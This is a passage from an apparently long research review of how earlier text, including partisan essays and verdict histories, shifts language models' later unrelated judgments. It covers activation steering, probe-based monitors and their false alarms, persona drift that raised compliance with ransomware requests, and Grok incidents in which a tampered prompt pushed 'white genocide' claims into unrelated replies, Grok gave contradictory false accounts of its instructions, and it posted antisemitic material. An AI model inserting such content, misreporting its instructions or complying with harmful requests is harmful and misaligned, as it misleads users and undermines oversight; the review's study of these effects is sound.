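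The overall rate of 15.3% is close to the share of survey answers that some models changed after reading partisan books in Geng and colleagues' experiment. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but Temkit's result shows that earlier text that isn't political can change answers at a similar rate.

### More "yes" after every kind of history

Temkit measured the shift with a bias score:

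BS = P(r | history) − P(r | no history)

Here r is "yes" after a mostly-"yes" history and "no" after the other two histories. The average score was −0.054 (Cohen's d of −0.17). Temkit describes this as a move of about five percentage points towards "no", but the results for the separate conditions imply the opposite.

| History | Bias score | Change in "yes" answers (percentage points) | Compared with balanced history |
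|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 | +1.2 |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 | 0 |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 | −4.8 |

According to the formula, all three histories made "yes" more likely, by 8.9 points on average. The headline figure is smaller because it combines scores that count "yes" answers with scores that count "no" answers, so the changes partly cancel out.

Other results in the paper support this reading. Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of 0.13 on the code questions, and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 0.14. Every history raised that probability in both models. After 50 balanced verdicts, their bias scores for code were −0.30 and −0.45. These scores can't mean that "yes" became less likely, because a probability of 0.13 or 0.14 can't fall that far. Nano also rejected the comment "The government is lying to us about this. Wake up people!" in all ten runs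 when it appeared alone, but approved it every time after ten mostly negative verdicts.

The earlier verdicts may have shown the models how strict to be. Without a history, Nano and Llama rejected nearly all the code, including code that Temkit considered clearly good. If a history of correct verdicts led them to apply a more reasonable standard, part of the shift was an improvement. Verdicts on clearly bad items hardly changed, which fits this explanation. However, "yes" was the favourable answer in all three areas, so the models may simply have become more likely to say "yes". Temkit asked two models the reverse question, whether the code should be rejected, but reported only the relative size of the shifts, not their direction.

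### Moving away from earlier verdicts

The last column of the table separates the effect of the verdicts' lean from the effect of having any history. Compared with a balanced history, models said "yes" less often after mostly "yes" verdicts and slightly more often after mostly "no" verdicts. The gap was wider for borderline items. Temkit's regression implies that "yes" answers to these rose by 20.7 points after mostly "no" verdicts, 16.1 after balanced ones and 3.9 after mostly "yes" ones.

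This looks like a contrast effect, in which a mediocre program seems better after a series of bad ones. The earlier verdicts were all correct, so every rejected item was in fact bad, and the experiment can't show whether the models reacted to the verdicts or to the items.

*B-score* (2025) describes another case in which models move away from their earlier answers. Asked for a random number, GPT-4o chose 7 about 70% of the time. When it could see its previous answers to the same question, it spread its choices almost evenly. Seeing previous answers had little effect on subjective and hard questions and none on easy ones. Avoiding repetition makes sense when choosing at random but would be an error when judging applicants.

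Simhi and colleagues found the opposite pattern, in which one refusal made another more likely, and they link that persistence to the geometry of the model's internal activations. Earlier text can therefore make a later answer either more or less similar to it. A political essay might have either effect, so a study shouldn't assume that a left-wing essay will make later judgments more left-wing.

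### Uncertain items and differences between models

Temkit also grouped the items by how consistently each model had answered them without a history. The average bias score was −0.041 (d = −0.15) for items a model had answered the same way every time, and −0.135 (d = −0.36) for items on which its answers had split about 7 to 3 or more evenly.

The size of the shift, ignoring its direction, also rose with the model's uncertainty (a correlation of 0.47). Chance explains some of that correlation. If a model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" to an item, two sets of ten runs will differ by about 18 percentage points on average even if nothing else changes. Chance affects the signed scores less, because random differences in opposite directions tend to cancel.

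An employer therefore has the most reason to worry about borderline applicants. Temkit didn't test hiring, but a small shift matters most when the model could have decided either way, and earlier text may also have the most influence in those cases. A political study that used only excellent and very weak résumés could easily miss an effect.

The results also varied between models.

| Model | Average bias score | Cohen's d |
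|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.129 | −0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | −0.120 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.094 | −0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.077 | −0.22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.074 | −0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.071 | −0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.060 | −0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.041 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.038 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.016 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3 4B | +0.025 | +0.19 |
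| Qwen3 30B | +0.032 | +0.10 |

The scores for Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3 30B were not significantly different from zero. Qwen3 4B had a positive score. Under the formula, a positive score means a model followed the earlier verdicts or, after a balanced history, answered "no" more often, although Temkit calls this model's score "contrarian". The averages in the table combine all three histories, so they don't show which of these happened.

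Larger models mostly had smaller scores than smaller models from the same company. Cohen's d understates the difference because it divides by the spread of scores across items, which was also smaller for the larger models. From GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.2, d halves, but the score falls by two thirds. From Haiku to Opus, d falls by less than a quarter and the score by almost half. Gemini Pro, however, had a higher score than Gemini Flash, though Temkit had much less data on both.

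About 7% of all answers, and 22% of those from Claude Opus 4.6, were too unclear to count as "yes" or "no". Temkit recalculated the overall effect under the two most extreme assumptions about these answers, and d ranged from −0.32 to −0.03, so they could change the size of the effect considerably.

### Length, position and unrelated questions

Longer histories had little additional effect. For each kind of history, the correlation between length and bias score was between −0.055 and 0.034. The overall correlation was −0.001, but this is weaker evidence because it could hide a real trend: a steady rise in "yes" answers would raise the score after one kind of history and lower it after the other two. Temkit didn't test histories of fewer than five verdicts, so the shift may begin with the first one.

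Llama 3.2 3B was an exception in a separate test on code. Its probability of a "yes" answer was higher after 50 verdicts than after five, by 4 points when the verdicts were mostly "no" and by 13 points when they were mostly "yes".

Temkit also tested whether position matters by placing five mostly negative verdicts at the start of a 50-turn history, at the end or spread throughout. The other 45 turns were balanced. The average bias scores for Nano and Llama on code were −0.36, −0.39 and −0.38, compared with about −0.375 on the same items after 50 balanced verdicts. Temkit concludes that five such verdicts have the same effect anywhere, but they seem to have had almost no effect, so the test can't show whether their position matters.

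The most useful comparison for political research replaced the earlier verdicts with 50 general-knowledge questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. By the formula, these questions and answers raised Nano's approval of code by 5 points, which was not statistically significant, and Llama's by 18. After 50 balanced verdicts on code, approval rose by 30 points for Nano and 45 for Llama. Most of the shift therefore came from having judged similar items, but unrelated questions alone changed many of Llama's verdicts.

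### Meaning and form

The meaning of a text can affect what a model writes next, and so can its form, such as its length, its layout or whether it consists of examples to continue. An experiment from April 2026 tried to separate the two effects by placing five short examples before an unrelated request.

When the examples were numbers with strong cultural associations, the output of two larger models shifted towards darker, authoritarian and stigmatised themes. The smallest model showed no such shift. But nonsense strings, which had no such associations, also disrupted the output. Anyone who compared the numbers only with a prompt without examples would have attributed both effects to the numbers' meaning.

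Although this result concerned the themes of generated text, not judgments with a correct answer, it suggests that the meaning of earlier material may influence larger models more, because a model has to recognise an association before it can be influenced by it. Temkit's shifts, which came mostly from the form of the history, were generally smaller in larger models.

Civelli and colleagues' results on political abuse fit the same pattern. Left-wing personas made the small Llama model flag more posts regardless of target, while the large one's decisions depended on whom each post attacked. The pattern is only a hypothesis, because it comes from few models and very different tasks. If it holds, newer models could be less affected by earlier text in general but more affected by its politics.

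### Themes that reappear in a later task

In psychology, *priming* is the influence of earlier exposure on later behaviour without a deliberate attempt to recall that exposure. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models for something similar, using 100 pairs of conversations. In each pair, one conversation began with a vivid paragraph of about 150 words on a theme such as the deep sea, and the other began with a dry technical text of similar length, for instance on standards for shipping containers. Both continued with the same technical exchange and ended with the same creative task, such as proposing three codenames for a data-compression library.

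GPT-4o-mini compared the two answers and scored how much the vivid theme had influenced the first. Scores ran from 0 to 95, but were capped at 20 if no words echoed the theme and at 40 if the answer shared only one aspect of it, such as its setting or mood. The models' averages ranged from 42.7 for Llama-3.3-70B to 52.0 for o4-mini-high. The researchers' scoring guide describes 45 to 60 as a strong influence. The earlier theme therefore often seems to have persisted after the subject changed, even though nobody asked the models to use it.

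The scores are hard to interpret. The judge looked for the theme in one answer of each pair, and Qin and colleagues don't report how it would score two answers that both followed neutral texts. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of a score of 45 comes from chance resemblances. The narrow range of scores across such different models might also reflect how the judge tends to score.

The benchmark counts a strong influence, like the one behind a nautical codename, as a success because it is meant to test whether models absorb experience without being reminded of it. The same tendency would be a fault in a model that scores résumés. Even within the benchmark, models with stronger thematic influence broke the creative tasks' constraints more often (a correlation of 0.63).

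Still, this benchmark is the best template here for a political experiment. A researcher could replace the deep-sea text with a partisan essay and the codename task with an evaluation of an accountant's résumé. The experiment would keep the matched neutral text, and the intervening exchange and final task would still be the same in both conditions. It would also need an essay from the opposing political side, which has no equivalent in the benchmark's pairs.

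### Switching from one task to another

In *LLM Task Interference*, Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) gave four models up to six turns of one task, with the correct answers filled in, then asked them a question from a different task. The table shows the change in accuracy on 99 algebra questions after six turns, as a percentage of each model's accuracy without earlier turns.

| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
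|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising news | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Answering questions about tweets | −14.1% | −7.6% | −12.3% | −8.5% |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |
| More algebra | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |

The percentages make the changes look larger than they are. Without earlier turns, Mistral answered only 21 of the 99 questions correctly, fewer than the roughly 25 expected from guessing among four options, so its drop of 22.6% amounts to about five questions. GPT-4's drop of 7.6% amounts to about four.

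When the later task was to judge about 1,070 film reviews, switching from another task changed accuracy by less than 3%, except that Llama's accuracy fell by 5.3% after algebra. All four models judged about 87% to 92% of the reviews correctly. As in Temkit's experiment, earlier text seems to have had less influence where the models had less difficulty.

Some of the errors were formatting errors, which GPT-3.5 and Mistral were prone to on multiple-choice questions after a change of task. The prompts asked for answers inside special tags, so a response could contain the right answer and still be marked wrong. An audit of résumé scores should therefore report missing or malformed scores separately, so that formatting problems aren't mistaken for harsher judgments.

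Gupta, Sheth and colleagues also proposed a measure of sensitivity that doesn't require a correct answer. It compares the probability of the model's original response, r*, with and without the earlier turns, h:

τ = average of log [P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h)]

Here, u is the final request. If the probability of the original response falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. A value of zero means that, on average, the earlier turns made the original response neither more nor less likely.

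This measure can be large even when accuracy barely changes. For Llama, τ was 31.5 on algebra when the earlier examples were also algebra, but accuracy fell by only 1.4%. Earlier examples can make the exact wording of a response much less likely without changing the answer, so the probability of the verdict is more informative for a study of spillover than the probability of the whole response.

The researchers also asked four chatbots to rank the tasks by similarity, to test whether less similar tasks interfere more. The relationship was weak. The chatbots ranked film reviews as the task least like algebra, yet Mistral did better at algebra after film reviews. So the influence of a political stance may not fade steadily as the later task becomes less related to it.

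As a control, the researchers gave Llama and Mistral random conversations that the models had generated themselves. These conversations didn't affect accuracy on film reviews but did affect it on algebra, especially in Llama. The researchers conclude that the change of task causes most of the interference, not the mere presence of unrelated text, though this conclusion is least secure for Llama's algebra results.

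### What a political experiment needs to compare

Any earlier text can change a later answer, so a political experiment needs at least four runs: one with no earlier text, one with neutral text, and one for each side. If S₀, Sₙ, Sₗ and Sᵣ are the average scores in these runs (r for right, l for left), three differences separate the possible effects:

- Effect of neutral text: Sₙ − S₀
- Effect shared by both political texts: (Sₗ + Sᵣ)/2 − Sₙ
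- Directional effect: (Sᵣ − Sₗ)/2

Suppose that an accountant's résumé scores 74 alone, 71 after an essay on beekeeping, 70 after a left-wing essay and 66 after a right-wing one. The score drops eight points after the right-wing essay, but only two of those points follow the direction of the politics. Three are also lost after the beekeeping essay, and another three are the average additional loss after a political essay from either side. The average score after a political essay is 68, which is two points above the score after the right-wing essay and two below the score after the left-wing one. Comparing the right-wing essay only with no essay would not separate these effects.

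The shared loss of three points would still be spillover, though not partisan. A study that compared only the left-wing and right-wing essays would miss it, and a study with only one political essay couldn't separate it from the directional effect.

The choice of neutral text also matters. General-knowledge questions and balanced verdicts on code, which both seem neutral, differed in their effects on Nano and Llama by 25 points or more. The control for a series of answered political questions, like those Bianchi and colleagues used, should therefore be a series of answered questions on another subject, not an essay. If the model has to argue for something in the political text, it should also have to in the neutral text, because arguing a case might make a model more critical or more agreeable whatever the subject.

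## What measurements inside the model show

The experiments so far compare a model's answers with and without some earlier text. They can show that the text changed an answer, but not how. With open models, researchers can also record the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and check whether the answer changes.

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The activations for one token at one layer form a *hidden state*. *Attention* is the only step that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model calculates how much weight to give every earlier token, then adds in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. Many units called *attention heads* do this in parallel. An essay from three turns earlier can therefore affect a résumé score only through attention, either directly or through the text in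 between.

### A risk preference that changes choices of colour

The phone-case question comes from a larger experiment on whether a persona affects only what it should. Ren and colleagues gave a simulated user one trait, such as a taste for risk, and asked two kinds of question. The trait should affect one kind, such as choosing between a sales region with variable sales and one with stable sales. It shouldn't affect the other, such as choosing a bright or a muted phone case. The researchers then varied what the prompt said about colour:

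- nothing at all
- a direction, such as "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes"
- no preference, such as a statement that the user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation

When the prompt gives a direction, a model can pass the test by always picking the option the prompt favours. A prompt with "no preference" is harder because it doesn't point to an answer.

The main test used 477 simulated decisions and five open models with 24 to 32 billion weights. A second test used 160 newly written questions and replaced one model with a smaller, newer one. The table shows how often changing the first trait moved the unrelated choice by a total variation distance of more than 0.15.

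| Test | Direction stated | "No preference" stated |
|---|---|---|
| 477 simulated decisions | 0% to 3.6% | 37.7% to 76.3% |
| 160 new questions | at most 0.3% | 51% to 81% |

Stating a direction nearly removed the shift, but much of it remained with "no preference". In the main test, the shift was above the threshold both with colour unstated and with "no preference" in 1,240 cases, and it went in the same direction under both conditions in 1,237 of them.

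When the researchers asked which preference the prompt described, the models usually answered correctly. In 515 of 800 combinations of model and question, the model gave the right answer at least 90% of the time and still shifted its choices by more than the threshold. Politics might therefore affect the score a model gives an applicant, even when the model correctly answers that it should not.

One possible explanation is that risk-taking and bright colours both suggest intensity. That can't be the only cause, because a user's attitude to time also affected most choices between horizontal and vertical layouts. The effect varied between models. When models chose between red and blue of equal saturation, two shifted on almost none of the 40 questions and two others on more than four fifths.

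These shifts can distort a result that a researcher cares about. In a simulated investment task, the prompt said that the user had no colour preference and that brochure colours were random. Risk-loving users chose the volatile fund more often than cautious users did, by 95.0 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure and by 69.5 points when it had the muted one. Three of the five models account for almost all of this average gap of 25.5 points. The other two had gaps close to zero or slightly negative.

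### Blocking the route from the persona to the choice

Information about risk could reach the colour choice by two routes. It could change how the model represents the "no preference" sentence, before any options appear, or the model could use the risk description directly while comparing the options. Ren and colleagues blocked the attention connections for each route in turn and measured the remaining shift on 80 questions as a total variation distance.

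| Model | Nothing blocked | Route through the "no preference" sentence blocked | Direct route to the options blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.505 | 0.347 | 0.141 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.400 | 0.479 | 0.049 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.295 | 0.461 | 0.049 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.253 | 0.302 | 0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.188 | 0.429 | 0.034 |

Blocking the direct route cut the shift by 72.1% to 87.8%, and the models still reported the user's lack of preference correctly at least 97.7% of the time. Blocking randomly chosen heads or stretches of text had weak or inconsistent effects, so the reduction wasn't just a result of damaging the model. Blocking the other route reduced the shift in Gemma but increased it in the other four models.

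The same connections also carry the persona's intended effect. When the researchers blocked the 20% of heads that contributed most to the direct route, the average shift in unrelated choices fell from 0.328 to 0.096, but only 52% of the intended effect on risky choices remained. When they blocked all the heads, 3% of the intended effect remained. No level of blocking left both a small unwanted shift and a large intended effect in all five models.

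A stated direction works differently. In attention, the weights determine how much each earlier token contributes, and the values are the information those tokens contribute. The researchers copied each in turn from a prompt with a stated direction into a run with "no preference". Swapping the values cut the shift by 87.3% to 99.3%, while swapping the weights had a much smaller and less consistent effect. The model therefore still uses the risk description, but the stated colour preference outweighs it.

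A strong preference leaves little room for other influences because it already brings the probability of one option close to 100%. Changing the user's attitude to risk under "no preference" moved the log-odds of a colour choice by 2.95 to 9.85, depending on the model. A shift of 2.95 raises an option's probability from 50% to 95%. A stated colour preference added at least 6.2, which alone raises the probability from 50% to 99.8%. It also reduced the effect of risk attitude to at most 0.72, enough to raise 99.8% to only 99.9%.

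A stated direction has its own drawbacks. In some models, a preference for muted colours also made the simulated user less willing to take risks in the sales question. In Qwen3-32B, the risk trait kept only 82% of its intended effect in the main test.

### What carries over to a political stance

Risk and colour aren't political, but parts of the result should apply more widely. Any earlier text reaches a later judgment through attention, and correctly stating that something is irrelevant doesn't guarantee that it won't affect the judgment. The experiment also shows that a model can use the same connections for wanted and unwanted effects, so simply cutting them is a poor remedy.

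An essay on immigration may affect a résumé score in the same way, but this is conjecture. The persona in these experiments was a short description of a user, and the model had to choose on that user's behalf, whereas an employer wants the model's own assessment of the applicant. The phone cases also had the same price, fit and grip, so the model had little else to base a choice on, while a résumé contains qualifications. If clear qualifications act like a stated direction, politics should affect the scores of clearly qualified or unqualified applicants less and those of borderline applicants most, as it did with borderline items in Temkit's experiment. The attention results also don't cover long conversations, since the only test over ten turns concerned a repair to the prompt.

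The form of the judgment may also matter. Ren and colleagues also tried removing directions from the activations, an approach related to the edit Karvonen and Marks used on race and gender. Their best version removed 56% to 86% of the unwanted shift in ratings on a seven-point scale, but only 13% to 31% of the shift in choices between two options. They suggest that a rating depends on one fixed direction, while a choice depends on a comparison that differs from question to question. A score from 0 to 100 might therefore be easier to correct than a decision between two applicants. But Karvonen and Marks's edit worked on yes-or-no interview decisions, so the difference may depend on the trait or on where in the model the edit is made.

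### Pushing a model to the left or right

Other researchers have changed the political content of activations directly. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, used *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict a property from activations. The probes predicted how liberal or conservative US lawmakers were, as measured by their votes in Congress, from the activations of three small models prompted with the lawmakers' names. Zhang then *steered* each model by adding to the activation x of selected attention heads:

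x′ = x + α σ θ

Here θ is the direction found by the probe, σ is how much the activations normally vary at that head, and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model to the left and a positive one to the right.

In the first task, the models judged whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama-2 7B labelled most of the statements conservative when Zhang pushed it to the left, and most of them liberal when Zhang pushed it to the right. The statements were the same both times, so the push seems to have shifted the model's reference point for judging them.

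Llama-3.1 8B did the opposite, labelling more statements liberal after a push to the left. Zhang reports 15 correlations between the strength of the push and the labels, one for each combination of model and number of heads. Each is based on only seven strengths, so it has to exceed about 0.75 in size to be statistically significant. The ten that do are consistent within each model, although the signs of the full set look erratic. Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5 7B moved one way and Llama-3.1 the other. Auditors therefore can't assume that a left-wing influence will shift every model's verdicts in the same direction.

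The second task was to predict whether a liberal or a conservative would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The model nearly always predicted that the liberal would vote for Biden, and steering hardly changed this. For the conservative, steering had weak or inconsistent effects. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a thesis that extends the study, Zhang (2026) suggests that the words "liberal" and "conservative" in the prompt may have already pushed the activations so far that steering could add little. That would fit Fu and colleagues' finding that a user's identity and opinion together had much less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

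In the third task, Llama-2 was told to rewrite the same 240 statements in neutral language. GPT-5 judged the rewrites more left-wing when the model was pushed left and more right-wing when it was pushed right. One rewrite of a statement about transgender rights gained a reference to "systemic oppression". This task is the closest of the three to spillover, because the prompt asked for neutrality. However, Zhang used pushes strong enough to make some of the text incoherent and did not measure how far an ordinary partisan essay moves the activations.

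Other studies have also used steering to change models' political answers. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, shifted answers in several languages. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its political directions could change the leaning of generated responses.

Evidence on subjects outside politics is more limited. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a direction in Llama-3.1 8B that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress, then pushed the model along it. When asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested cities such as Portland and Seattle after a push to the left, and Omaha and Tulsa after a push to the right. Answers about the American Dream and the problems of young people also changed, but Tam considers answers about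 cars and home energy unaffected. Tam shows only one answer per direction for each of these five questions, so chance may explain some of the differences. The method was also unreliable on political subjects. For example, a push to the right on a sentence about repealing Obamacare produced arguments against repeal.

### Persistence from one turn to the next

Steering shows what can happen if something moves the activations, but not whether an earlier turn moves them. Simhi and colleagues studied that question with refusals, flattery and factual errors. They measured persistence by adding two probabilities:

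persistence = P(behaviour now | behaviour before) + P(no behaviour now | no behaviour before)

If the previous turn has no influence, the sum is 1. For a model that refuses 70% of requests regardless of the previous turn, the sum is 0.7 + 0.3. The main results come from conversations in which each question resembled the one before. In a further test on Llama-3.1 8B, the researchers compared answers to the same question after different previous turns. The last column of the table is the sum of the probabilities they report for that test.

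| Behaviour (two sets of questions each) | Similar questions in a row, average of three models | Same question, different previous turn, Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.57 and 1.59 | 1.17 and 1.05 |
| Flattery | 1.33 and 1.14 | 1.20 and 1.13 |
| Factual errors | 1.13 and 1.12 | 1.03 and 1.03 |

Much of the persistence in refusals seems to come from the questions. Two similar dangerous requests in a row will both tend to get refusals, even if the model has no access to the first. When the question is held constant, the previous turn still matters, but much less. The columns cover different sets of models, so this comparison is rough. When the researchers shuffled the questions, similar requests no longer came one after another, which may be another reason persistence nearly disappeared.

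The researchers link persistence to the geometry of hidden states. For each behaviour, they averaged the hidden states of answers that showed it and of answers that didn't, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals and 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors. Across 18 combinations of model and question set, a larger angle went with greater persistence (rank correlation 0.78). When a model switched from one behaviour to the other, its hidden state moved through only 77% of the angle on average, as if part of the previous state remained.

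Simhi and colleagues describe this as a "geometric trap", but they didn't test whether changing the angle changes persistence. Shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but left the angles about the same, so a large angle isn't enough to keep a model in its previous behaviour. A partisan essay might produce a hidden state far from the one a neutral essay produces and still not change an accountant's score.

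In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such effects reach unrelated subjects. They found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones, then put a conversation about AI consciousness in the model's context. Afterwards, false answers to questions about consciousness lay on the "true" side of the direction. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, but its accuracy on general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, fell only from 99% to 95%. If politics works the same way, an essay on immigration would mostly affect judgments about immigration.

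### Can activations reveal a stance during a later task?

A probe that detects politics in a model's activations might be used to warn an employer that a political stance is still active when the model scores a résumé. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, Tam's probe scores the Republican one higher about 94% of the time. *Reading Between the Tokens* (2026) similarly measures how strongly persona descriptions activate directions associated with political parties.

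False alarms are a serious problem. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the tweet probe to 84 prompts on subjects from abortion to cooking steak. On the probe's scale, Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080. The prompts averaged 0.169, further right than the average Republican tweet, though the model's answers were balanced. A monitor that treated every positive score as Republican would have flagged almost all the prompts.

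Tam traces about 0.03 of the 0.169 offset to formal style. One component of the activations responds to numbered points, statistics and cited sources, which happened to be more common in the Republican tweets. Tam attributes a larger part, 0.114, to the average position of congressional tweets, but that average must lie between −0.086 and 0.080, which rules out 0.114 and leaves most of the offset unexplained. A résumé is also formal and full of figures, so it might raise the score even without any political text before it.

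A reading of a model's political activations can also be correct without predicting its output. Tam compared Llama-3.1 8B before and after the training that makes it a balanced assistant. Pushing activations along directions for particular political themes made the earlier version write partisan text, but the trained version still gave balanced answers. The training seems to have weakened the link between political activations and political text. It didn't remove the link entirely, because in *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing the trained model's activations along the whole partisan direction did change its output. Tam suggests that political signals could build up over a conversation until they overcome this training, but did not test this.

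Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations whose meaning changed during a conversation. Pushing the activations the same way along a direction could also have opposite effects at different points in the conversation. A political probe trained on single tweets might therefore give misleading results after twenty turns of chat.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured a broader property, how far a model has moved from its usual assistant persona. They measured this along a direction they found by comparing the model's activations during normal answers with its activations while playing hundreds of roles, such as consultant, ghost and demon. Discussions of emotional problems or of the model's own nature moved three open models away from the assistant persona, while coding and most writing tasks didn't. The latest user message explained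 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position along this direction, and the researchers conclude that this message matters more than the model's previous position. It is mildly reassuring that scoring a résumé is the kind of practical task that kept models close to their usual persona.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model's measured distance from the assistant persona in one turn predicts its behaviour in the next. They gave models a role and an unrelated question, then asked for harmful help, such as advice on a ransomware attack. The greater the distance in the first turn, the more often the model complied in the second (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). This is the closest any of these studies comes to a monitor for spillover, but the role was in the system prompt, so it still applied in the second turn. The measure also doesn't distinguish one role from another. Angel and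 demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon complied more often. A monitor of this kind might therefore detect a departure from the usual persona without showing whether it was to the political left or right.

### Three possible causes

A model might treat a political stance as an instruction that still applies when the task changes. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment shows that an explicit instruction can have a large effect on later answers. When they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers, its accuracy on general facts fell from 99% to 11.8%, compared with 95% after the conversation about consciousness. Instruction-following is a plausible cause of many of the persona results, especially where the prompt includes an instruction to judge as a partisan. It explains less about Ren and colleagues' results, because "no preference"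 is also part of the instructions, and a model that followed all of them would not let risk affect colour.

Learned associations explain that result better. Text on the internet links traits with one another, and a model trained on it may reproduce those links without being asked. Ren and colleagues found that the influence of risk on colour followed the pattern in versions of the models not yet trained to follow instructions. The influence persisted when the examples in the prompt showed the two traits as unrelated, but it changed direction when the examples reversed the usual link, so the context can override what the model learned earlier.

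Models also associate politics with everyday subjects. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two models could identify users' politics from posts that weren't explicitly political. Spillover would require the association to work in reverse, from politics to a judgment about something else. If it does, an essay about immigration should affect judgments of applicants more when their hobbies, home towns or former employers have political associations.

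The third possibility is that a model keeps its answers consistent with its earlier words. When Simhi and colleagues kept the question the same, small effects remained, which is some evidence for this. But Lampinen and colleagues found similar changes when they inserted a conversation written by another model, so the model doesn't need to have produced the words itself. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the activations switched each time the speaker changed. A science-fiction story presented as the model's own writing had much less effect. The role the text implies for the model seems to matter more than consistency with everything it has written.

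These causes can operate together, and no experiment has compared them for a political stance followed by an unrelated task. An experiment could present the same partisan essay as an instruction about how to judge, as the model's own earlier work, or as an article by someone else. If standing orders are the main cause, only the instruction should have a large effect. If consistency is the main cause, the model's own essay should have more effect than the article. Learned associations should produce some effect in all three cases. With an open model, researchers could also block attention to the user's request and to the essay separately while the model scores the résumé, to see which one the score depends on.

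## What incidents in deployed chatbots show

Companies sometimes change the system prompt of a chatbot in public use, and a few of these changes have put politics into answers to unrelated questions. The best-documented cases involve Grok. Anyone on the social network X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply in the thread. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected a random sample of 169,137 such exchanges from 7 March to 28 May 2025. Only 38% concerned politics, so an instruction that affected every answer would mostly affect answers about other subjects.

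### South Africa in unrelated replies

On 14 May 2025, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. The phrase refers to the claim, for which there is little evidence, that attackers are systematically killing white farmers there because of their race. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, and that the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI didn't publish the wording of the change. The replies continued for a few hours. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change and acknowledged that the change had bypassed the company's review process.

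The users' questions were unrelated to South African politics. One user posted a photo of a grassy landscape and asked where it was. Axios' *Musk's Grok makes "white genocide" claims on X about South Africans* (2025) quotes the reply, in which Grok couldn't identify the place but called farm attacks in South Africa "real and brutal", then added that crime there affects all races. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok answered the question and then wrote about white farmers. A reporter for the technology site Gizmodo asked "is this true?" under a photo of a puppy, and Grok replied that the genocide claim was highly contested and set out both sides.

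These replies brought up the instruction's topic without clearly supporting its position. In the baseball answer, the political passage came after the statistics and there is no sign that it changed them, so the answer is not strictly spillover. The puppy reply is a more serious failure because the political text replaced the answer.

It also isn't clear that the instruction spread to topics it didn't cover. It may have told Grok to raise the subject everywhere, in which case Grok was just following it. Grok's own explanations don't settle this, because a model can write a plausible account of its instructions that isn't true. In a reply quoted by the technology site VentureBeat, Grok wrote that xAI had instructed it to treat the genocide claim as real, and that this conflicted with its design to give evidence-based answers. In another reply, it said it had been told to reflect this view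 even when the question was unrelated. Later it denied having received any such order and blamed its training data. xAI's statement contradicts the denial but doesn't confirm the details of the earlier replies.

It is also unclear what share of Grok's answers the prompt change affected. When Ars Technica published *xAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa* (2025), a search of Grok's replies still found "dozens if not hundreds" that raised the subject in unrelated conversations, although many had already disappeared. Bobek and colleagues' sample alone averages about 2,000 exchanges a day, so these answers could have been a small or large share of the day's total. The sample can't be used to determine which, because it excludes exchanges in which either post was no longer available. The incident still shows that one change to a prompt can put a political topic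 into many unrelated answers.

A few days later, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many Jews died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025), a German news site about AI, notes that xAI didn't clarify whether the change of 14 May caused this. If it did, this would be better evidence of spillover than the baseball reply, because an instruction about one political subject would have changed a factual answer about another.

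### Antisemitic posts after instructions about tone

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the new text also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic and white nationalist material and called itself "MechaHitler".

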